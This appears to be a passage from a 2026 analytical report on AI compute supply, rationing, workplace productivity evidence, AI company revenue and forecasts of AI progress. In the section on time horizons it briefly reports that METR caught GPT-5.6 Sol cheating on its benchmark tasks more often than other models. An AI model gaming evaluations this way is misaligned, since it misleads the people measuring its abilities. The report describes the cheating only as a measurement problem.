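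Estimating useful work from the world's stock of AI chips as if they all ran language models could overstate the compute available for office work and coding several times over. Some of those chips run recommendation systems, such as the one that picks the next video on Instagram. That system earns money for Meta, but it doesn't do a task that someone would otherwise have spent working hours on.

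It also means that the leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their combined share doubles in about two and a half years. They can also get compute from rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

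### How companies ration compute

By the spring of 2026, demand for compute exceeded supply at some companies. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, and in late March heavy users of Claude complained of reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic had made sessions use up those limits faster at peak hours and had stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions.

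Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher the magazine interviewed, says flat rates cause trouble because someone who uses AI ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve. A heavy user of an office suite, by contrast, costs the provider little more than a light one. An AI provider can limit use, raise prices or send easy questions to cheaper models, as ChatGPT does by default. Heim thinks the companies chose limits so that everyone would keep some access, and he expects higher prices eventually.

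Capping tokens per subscriber moves compute from heavy users to light ones, which probably lowers the share used for work. A cap can stop an engineer's agent during the workday, but it makes no difference to someone who wants a recipe. Charging by the token favours users who get the most value from each token or have the largest budgets. Tiered subscriptions, such as ChatGPT's plans at $20 and $200 a month, fall somewhere between caps and per-token pricing.

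Companies can also drop whole products. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex each week was climbing to four million. This is the clearest case of a shift from consumer use to work, although some people used Sora professionally and its closure may have had other causes. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes OpenAI's earlier plans as unfocused, with projects in video, shopping, wearable devices and a social network.

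Lower quality is a less visible form of rationing. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic's attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, once for more than a month. Usage records would show the same engineers doing the same kind of work, but not that more of their attempts were failing.

Epoch AI expects scarcity to push up the price of the largest models, which would then go mainly to the most productive uses, such as coding. Everyday users would move to smaller models, which are improving quickly and should soon match today's best. This forecast is reasonable within a company deciding how much to spend on its own engineers. Across different people, though, what buyers will pay depends on what they can afford as much as on how productive they are. An employer in California may be able to pay $300 a day for an engineer's tokens, while a freelancer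 in a poor country who would save just as many hours can't.

Wages widen this gap. Anthropic found that work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as conversations about tasks from the worst-paid third. If higher prices drew still more compute towards well-paid work, the monetary value of the output might rise while the hours of work saved stayed flat or fell, because a measure based on hours counts a lawyer's hour the same as a clerk's.

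Consumer use can also cover its costs when users pay nothing. Axios noted in February 2026 that the growth of personal conversations on ChatGPT could help OpenAI's new advertising business. If advertisers pay enough to appear in those conversations, OpenAI will have a commercial reason to keep devoting compute to them when chips are scarce, as Meta has long had for its recommender systems.

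## Workplace evidence: what heavier AI use produces

An employer who pays for $300 of tokens a day is betting that the tokens will produce finished work. The closest thing to a direct test is OpenAI's account of its own researchers, released in two parts in September and November 2026. It tracks how much the researchers spent on coding agents and how often the agents succeeded, over much the same months.

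### Spending and success at OpenAI

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to assess the outcomes of researchers' requests to agents and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI estimates that the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

Spending grew far faster. The figures below value each researcher's daily use of agents at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

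| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| April | about $50 | |
| June | about $150 | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) estimated the April and June figures from OpenAI's chart, and the September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The median was still $162 in July, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*, so it nearly quadrupled within weeks. Willison guesses that researchers had just got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

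Median spending rose about 48-fold from April to October, doubling roughly every month. An October analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found the same rate. In the latest month, the median rose by only 62%, though spending at the 90th percentile still doubled.

Spending in March was probably below April's $50, so it grew at least 48-fold while success on the shorter tasks doubled. Researchers were also attempting many more tasks, and a success rate measures only the share of attempts that succeed, so these figures don't imply that a dollar bought 24 times less useful work. If the cost of attempting an hour of human work had stayed the same, then by the identity for useful work, 48 times the spending and twice the success rate would give 96 times the useful work.

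Researchers probably don't get work at the price METR's benchmark suggests. In METR's published runs, agents cost roughly 3% of what a human would charge, or $3.60 for work that would take a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. At that price, $2,400 a day would pay for attempts at about 670 hours of human work. If 46% of those attempts succeeded, every researcher would have the output of 38 extra people.

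The researchers' own valuation is much lower. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If output is proportional to headcount, six people with agents do as much as ten without, so agents add two thirds of a person per researcher. A smaller poll suggests a higher value. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. These are answers to hypothetical questions, but even one extra engineer per researcher is far fewer than 38.

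Part of the gap probably comes from larger models and longer sessions, and part from jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as watching a training run all night. Agent time grew less than spending. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, and Infobae dates the start of this 11-fold rise to May. If the median researcher spent about $100 a day in May, spending rose 24-fold over the same period, and an hour of agent time would cost about twice as much as before, although this comparison may mix a median with an average.

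At list prices, paying $2,400 a day for two thirds of a researcher's work makes sense only if a researcher costs more than $3,600 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but the agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

The rise in success rates is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that part of it may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. It reported in September that researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Agents are best at those two jobs, with success rates of 72% for technical questions and 79% for monitoring. They succeeded 35% of the time at launching training runs, 29% at building training and evaluation environments, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

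Suppose agents succeeded on 25% of coding tasks and 79% of monitoring tasks. If researchers who had delegated only coding switched 40% of their requests to monitoring, their average success rate would rise from 25% to 47% without any improvement in the model. If they instead delegated harder coding tasks as they came to trust their agents, the average would fall.

Counting only unaided successes also leaves out work that people and agents finish together. OpenAI says that over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report took at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends ten minutes helping an agent write a day's worth of code still saves most of a day.

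### Do real tasks lag further and further behind benchmarks?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's success rates to argue that benchmark time horizons badly overstate what agents do at work. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark to newer models are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, which forecast very fast progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

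A rough check is possible with METR's own formula, a logistic curve through success rates at different task lengths. If the two groups of OpenAI tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curves give these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than the four months METR finds on its benchmark. So the widening gap is mainly in reliability. Agents got much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but only slightly better at finishing short ones nearly every time. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of task lengths used to estimate them, so the 1.3 in particular could be very inaccurate.

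High success rates are also harder to reach in the workplace for reasons unrelated to an agent's ability. Benchmark designers remove impossible or unclear tasks, but busy researchers give them to agents without noticing. If one request in ten can't be completed, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a typical curve (k = 1 in METR's formula), that halves the 80% horizon but shortens the 50% horizon by only a fifth. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and broken tools and says the overall conclusions hardly change, but nobody knows how many such requests there were.

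The time horizons certainly differ in level. METR's 50% time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. That is about five times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's records from October, when researchers also had newer models. The 11.3-hour estimate itself depends on how METR treats cheating. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software, and counted those runs as failures. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded what its tasks can reliably measure.

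METR had said that an expert in the relevant field might finish its tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed, so a fivefold gap is unsurprising. METR had also listed ways in which its tasks are easier than real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom carry a heavy penalty. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about the replacement of human workers. That conclusion goes too far if 50% time horizons on office tasks really are growing nearly as fast as those on the benchmark.

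Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon in hours as the length of job a manager can safely hand over. The claim that the gap between the two keeps growing is weaker, since it depends on the 80% threshold and on four months of data from one company. METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before counts against that claim. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the estimate as confirming the faster forecasts. But it comes from an index of test scores, so Naam's complaint about tests applies to it too.

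### Trials with experienced developers

Unlike company records, METR's randomised trial of early 2025 could show what people using AI would have done without it. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

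The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current agents. The finding about self-reports still holds. Developers who had just done the work misjudged the time saved by roughly 40 percentage points, believing AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these results unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without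 it.

Keeping tasks out of the trial can hide a benefit. If AI halves the time on four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 20%. But if the developer keeps those four out of the trial, METR measures no saving. It's also unclear how many minutes to count toward each task when developers run several agents at once.

In its February progress report, METR (2026) pointed to automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another way to measure the effect. Epoch AI tried something similar for 41 core contributors to Codex's public code, using language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier.

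If the estimates are anywhere near right, no engineer could have done those days' work alone, so AI must be saving some of them a lot of time. Epoch treats the result as an upper bound. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs, and a long change isn't necessarily valuable. A trial that loses its best tasks underestimates the time saved, while a transcript study overestimates it, and the two results for 2026 are far apart.

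### Paid work, judged by people who know the job

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 tested AI on real professional work and produced very different results. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and product design. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version, and the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model in the first round won or tied in just under half of comparisons, and three months later GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

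Much of the contrast comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks come with a full brief and the necessary files, and usually require a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The freelance projects were bigger, with a median of over 11 hours of human work, and many required a 3D model or an edited video. The work is also judged by different standards. A report can beat a colleague's in a side-by-side comparison and still contain an error that stops a client from paying for it.

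Both results are old for this field. In June 2026, the best setup on another set of professional jobs, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 26.2%, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). That is much higher than the 2.5% on freelance work, but the tasks differ, so the two scores don't show a trend. The newer score also predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2.

To test whether gains on GDPval go with heavier use, OpenAI grouped the tasks by company department. It then compared the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on each department's tasks with the growth in that department's use of the largest models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, so benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With so few departments, the true correlation could plausibly be zero. Use was measured in requests sent, so the result doesn't show whether those departments got more done.

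### Checking and rework

For a piece on how close AI was to taking their job, an Epoch AI researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 analyse data and write an article about the results. The article looked fine at first, but the style and some of the facts were off in so many places that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The attempt wasted time because someone had to read the draft closely to discover this.

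How much time a given success rate saves depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking the agent's version takes 45 minutes whether or not it is usable. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, delegating saves an average of 41 minutes of work but adds 45 minutes of checking, a net loss of 4 minutes per task. At October's rate of 46%, it saves 83 minutes of work for the same checking time, a net gain of 38 minutes. If checking took 90 minutes, delegating would lose time at both rates.

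This may help explain why researchers' spending took off when it did. The need to check output also makes it easy to misjudge what a cheap model really costs. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* describes the case in which every result needs long corrections, so the token bill looks good but staff have to be paid for the time they spend correcting.

### Bottlenecks further along

Even usable output may have to wait for something else. In a July 2026 note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) modelled people who produce M times as much code as before but no more of anything else. If coding takes up a share β of their time, their output grows by

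**U = M^β**

If researchers spend half their time on coding and produce eight times as much code, their output grows by the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold. This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other inputs, such as ideas and careful analysis. If code is useless without a matching amount of analysis, extra code alone adds nothing, and researchers would have to move the time they save on coding into analysis to increase their output. If coding was half the job and becomes eight times faster, the whole job then takes 0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5, or 56% of the original time, and output grows 1.8-fold.

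OpenAI's reported gains also get smaller from one stage to the next. The typical research employee's agent output grew 124-fold between December and the September report, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Code shipped per active contributor across the company rose only "several-fold" from its level before 2025. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute to run them on. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's capability index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the field since late 2024. The small difference doesn't mean that agents contributed little, because index points aren't units of work and models take months to reflect the research behind them.

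The researchers still supply most of the ideas. Those who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. If that becomes common, agents would speed up more of the job, and the same extra code would yield more.

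Researchers also have to test ideas, and OpenAI says that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. A team that can run four experiments a month tests four ideas whether AI has suggested ten or a hundred. The longer list may still help if the researchers can tell which four ideas are best.

### When token use becomes the target

Because managers can measure token spending exactly but often can't measure the work it produces, some have treated token use itself as a sign of productivity, a habit known as tokenmaxxing. The Decoder points out that by this measure, an agent that spends two hours getting a task wrong looks more productive than one that gets it right in five minutes. It says Meta and Amazon have learned this from bad experience, which is a reason to doubt that the 60 trillion tokens Meta's staff used in a month produced a proportionate amount of work.

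Uber strongly encouraged employees to use AI tools and spent its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, Fortune reported. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, questioned whether the growing use of Claude Code clearly led to more useful features for customers. Uber then set spending limits for each user, according to IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens*. The same article covers Accenture, where internal audio obtained by 404 Media showed that non-technical staff were responsible for much of the token bill, partly because people used AI to turn PDF files into presentations.

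Neither case proves that the tokens were wasted. Macdonald's doubt was about features customers can see, but engineers also do a lot of maintenance that customers never notice. Some of the presentations at Accenture presumably saved someone a few hours of work.

Most companies spend far less on AI than OpenAI does. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, found that the median user at a typical company went from about $5 of AI use a month to $81 in the ten months to May 2026. By then, OpenAI's median researcher was using about that much in a day. Jellyfish says spending is no longer tied to output. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its product measures output, but the 16-fold rise itself comes from billing records. Starting from $5, the rise could come from people trying agents for the first time, and very little saved time would cover $81 a month.

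Spending can also change sharply while the work stays the same. Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent OpenClaw, ran up a $1.3 million bill in one month for about 100 coding agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, an optimised setup would have cost about $300,000. If he switched, his AI use as measured by spending would fall by more than three quarters, even with the same agents still at work.

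## Revenue and productivity statistics

AI companies' revenue, which includes what customers pay for tokens, is an appealing measure of useful work. It reflects the decisions of millions of buyers who thought the results were worth the price, and companies count sales far more carefully than anyone counts hours saved.

Revenue can greatly understate useful work. Suppose an agent does an hour of work for which an engineer would charge $120. If that work sells for 3% of the human cost, the ratio METR's published runs suggest, it adds $3.60 to revenue. If the price falls 13-fold, the same work adds 28 cents. Free use adds nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, which leaves more than a billion who don't.

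Revenue can also overstate useful work, because developers charge for tokens whether or not the user keeps the result. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, wrote that spending by its API customers, who pay by use, grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". But a failed attempt can cost an API customer as much as a successful one. In July, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar proposed a better measure that sales figures don't provide: the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors.

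### OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity

Friar also writes in the January article that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". Annualised revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a full year, was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, revenue grew 3.3-fold (20 ÷ 6) and capacity in gigawatts grew 3.2-fold (1.9 ÷ 0.6).

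The arithmetic is correct, but measuring capacity in gigawatts understates the growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents grew about 17-fold over the two years in which its revenue grew tenfold. Annualised revenue per H100-equivalent therefore fell from about $19,000 to about $11,500. Customers did not necessarily get less work from each chip, because the price of any given ability was also falling fast.

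OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026, so revenue still seems to be growing about as fast as compute, at least when compute is measured in dollars.

### Anthropic's revenue pulled ahead

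By contrast, Anthropic's stock-market filing shows revenue growing much faster than compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. For the third quarter, CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports increases of 1,127% in revenue and 382% in compute spending.

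| Company and period | Revenue | Compute | Compute measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2024 | × 3.0 | × 3.0 | gigawatts |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | × 3.3 | × 3.2 | gigawatts |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2026 | nearly × 3 (third quarter) | about × 3 (full year) | planned spending |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | × 14 | × 3.8 | spending |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | × 12 | × 4.8 | spending |

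Only part of Anthropic's compute serves customers. That part cost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion a year later, while revenue per dollar of serving cost rose about sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.84. Higher list prices probably don't explain the increase. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that the company estimates price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% that quarter instead of 47%. Customers must have bought many more tokens or moved to more expensive models, and Anthropic must have greatly reduced the cost of producing what it sold. The filing doesn't report these effects separately, so the 14-fold rise in revenue could correspond to a larger or smaller rise in work done.

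The two companies' revenue levels aren't directly comparable either. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, the first method records $100 and the second records $80. This difference affects growth rates less, unless the share of sales made through partners changes a lot.

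### Does capacity bring sales, or do sales pay for capacity?

Friar argues that more compute leads to better models and more customers, whose payments fund more compute. Friar also believes that OpenAI would have grown faster in those years with more capacity. The matching growth of compute and revenue doesn't show whether Friar is right, because any two quantities that triple every year will match, whether or not one affects the other.

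There is good evidence that capacity limits sales. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and it has had to ration use at busy times. A company that is turning work away should earn more revenue if it adds chips.

But Anthropic's quarterly figures for 2026 also show sales rising before capacity. The compute figures for the first two quarters come from splitting the half-year total using the second quarter's reported ratio.

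| 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it couldn't adjust quickly when demand surged in the second quarter. Revenue rose 144% while compute spending rose about two thirds. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Compute spending then grew 78%, faster than revenue, though part of that increase paid for higher prices rather than more chips.

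Better models can raise both revenue and compute, since they attract customers and investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi partly attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to a weak run of models while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. If that's right, Anthropic would have earned more revenue from the same increase in compute with better models.

The companies also differ in who pays for the chips. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so customers were largely covering its costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so investors paid for much of its capacity, expecting later sales. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters and its operating costs by about a quarter, but costs rose more in dollars.

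### Consumer and business revenue

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says business customers now bring in most of its revenue. By August, advertising in ChatGPT, which began in February 2026, was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reported to investors in September.

Customers who pay by use provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions provided 21%. Subscribers include engineers and office teams, so consumers probably account for much less than a fifth of revenue, not counting those who use other companies' apps built on Claude. About 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year accounted for 74% of revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms.

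Use for work accounts for a larger share of revenue than of compute. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that 40–50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 served free users. If paid business use grows while free use stays flat, revenue will grow faster than inference compute even if no task becomes cheaper to do.

### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI with the newsletter Exponential View, also tried to work out whether a single model pays for itself. They took the four months from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI's accounts don't separate its models, so they counted everything it sold in that period, including older models. These are the estimates as revised in March 2026:

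| GPT-5's four months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference compute | $4 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| R&D in the four months before release | $5 billion |

Inference costs left about $2 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30% (90% interval 25–45%). After other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, before paying Microsoft around 20% of revenue under their agreement. Neither figure includes R&D, which had cost $5 billion between o3's release in April and GPT-5's in August. GPT-5 therefore didn't cover its development costs while it was the flagship. At a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month, that would have taken ten months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

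The 30% margin is weak evidence about GPT-5 in particular, because Sevilla and colleagues had no data on inference costs for those months. They instead divided OpenAI's total inference costs for 2025 in proportion to revenue, which gives every part of the year the same margin. The R&D figure depends on which months one counts. Starting in April leaves out the work on o1 and o3 that GPT-5 built on, but the $5 billion also includes failed experiments and research that helped later models. Sevilla and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and don't think a loss on one model makes it a bad investment.

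*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, after paying for all its R&D, including work on models it hadn't yet released. It slipped back into loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million, but $2 billion of that quarter's costs were non-cash charges for matching donations.

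### AI investment and GDP

AI can raise GDP through investment or through higher productivity, but only the productivity gain is evidence of useful work. When a company builds a data centre, the construction and equipment count as investment and raise GDP straight away, even if the chips then stand idle. If AI later helps an accountant finish more audits in a week, GDP rises because the accountant produces more.

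So far the effect of investment is much easier to see. Epoch AI reports an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That was almost 40% of all growth, and more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. An estimate based on investment alone can overstate the boost to the American economy, because the US imports many of its AI chips and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

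### How AI use would appear in productivity

Revenue gives a rough idea of how much AI could have raised labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. OpenAI and Anthropic together sold about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. If every customer were an American business and received work worth twice what it paid, the net gain would be $108 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of a $30 trillion economy. If those customers instead got work at METR's benchmark price, 3% of what a human would charge, and half of all attempts succeeded, they would receive $1.8 trillion of work a year, about 6% of GDP.

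US productivity has grown by around 2% a year over the long run, so an extra 6% within a few years should be easy to see. A gain of 0.4% would be too small to distinguish from the usual swings and revisions. The true US figure is lower than either calculation implies, since many customers are abroad and some are consumers.

Even a rise in productivity wouldn't show that using AI had caused it. Anthropic's annual revenue is more than $6.6 million per employee, so average output per hour can rise simply because companies like it make up a larger part of the economy. New equipment of any kind also tends to raise output per hour.

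Productivity statistics can also miss real gains. If an employee finishes early thanks to AI and spends the afternoon reading the news, neither output nor paid hours change. If a law firm drafts contracts in half the time and halves its fees, measured output rises only if statisticians record that the same contract now costs less.

One way around this is to ask workers how much time AI saves them and scale their answers up to the whole economy. If a quarter of all workers saved 4% of their hours, for example, the economy would need 1% fewer hours for the same output. But if workers misjudge the time saved as badly as the developers in METR's first trial did, the error would be much larger than the 1% effect.

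### What free AI is worth to consumers

A chatbot that someone uses for free adds almost nothing to GDP, however much they value it. Economists can measure that value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in the US and estimated a value of at least $97 billion for 2024, the figure that Chatterji and colleagues cite. On average, users wanted $98 to go without it for a month, which is $1,176 over a year, so the total corresponds to about 82 million users.

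People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the same users would probably not have paid $98 a month for a subscription. But even a quarter of the estimate would be about six times OpenAI's worldwide revenue of $4 billion that year.

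## What the estimates imply for forecasts

A forecast of AI progress usually combines three estimates: how fast compute grows, how much a given increase in compute improves ability, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result. Forecasters often merge compute and algorithms into one quantity called effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth between two models as the factor by which a developer using the older model's algorithms would have had to increase compute to match the newer model. If the newer model used twice the compute, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

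On a logarithmic scale the two kinds of growth add up:

**growth in ability = r × (growth in compute + growth from algorithms)**

All growth here is in orders of magnitude a year, and r is the return to effective compute.

### If compute growth halves

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) applied this equation to METR's time horizons. To estimate r, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. They estimated r at about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold. They also estimated that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from 1.9 to 37.

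Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's capacity did from 2023 to 2025. That is 0.60 orders of magnitude, and algorithms add 0.54. If compute growth then halves to 0.30, compute only doubles each year, and the forecast depends on what happens to algorithms:

| | Compute | Algorithms | Time horizon | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | × 4 | × 3.5 | × 3.3 | 6.9 months | 1.9 years |
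| Only compute slows | × 2 | × 3.5 | × 2.4 | 9.4 months | 2.6 years |
| Both slow | × 2 | × 1.9 | × 1.8 | 13.9 months | 3.8 years |

A tenfold increase would take the best agents from 16 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, to roughly a working month.

Whitfill and colleagues expect both to slow, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. They use a standard economic model of research:

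**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

In the long run, the quality of algorithms grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the compute used for experiments, where λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Halving compute growth therefore halves growth in both algorithmic quality and time horizons. If researchers' labour also contributes, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

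OpenAI's own spending forecast has compute growing at its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In a projection based on this forecast, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slower period.

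These dates are already outdated because they assume the old seven-month doubling time, whereas horizons have lately doubled about every four months. At that pace, going from 16 hours to a working month takes about 13 months. The relative slowdown is a more durable result, but the evidence for it is thin, coming from only two model families. The curve also flattens a little for the largest models, and if that flattening is real, the delays are much longer. The historical trend can't show whether algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth did, because the two have grown together throughout.

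### The case for slower progress

Ord argues that once RL used about as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase in RL meant a large increase in total training compute. A trend line through 2024 and 2025 therefore includes a burst of progress that won't recur. He is right about the compute, but progress should have slowed by now if nothing else had replaced the gains from scaling RL. METR's evidence from Anthropic shows faster progress after October 2025.

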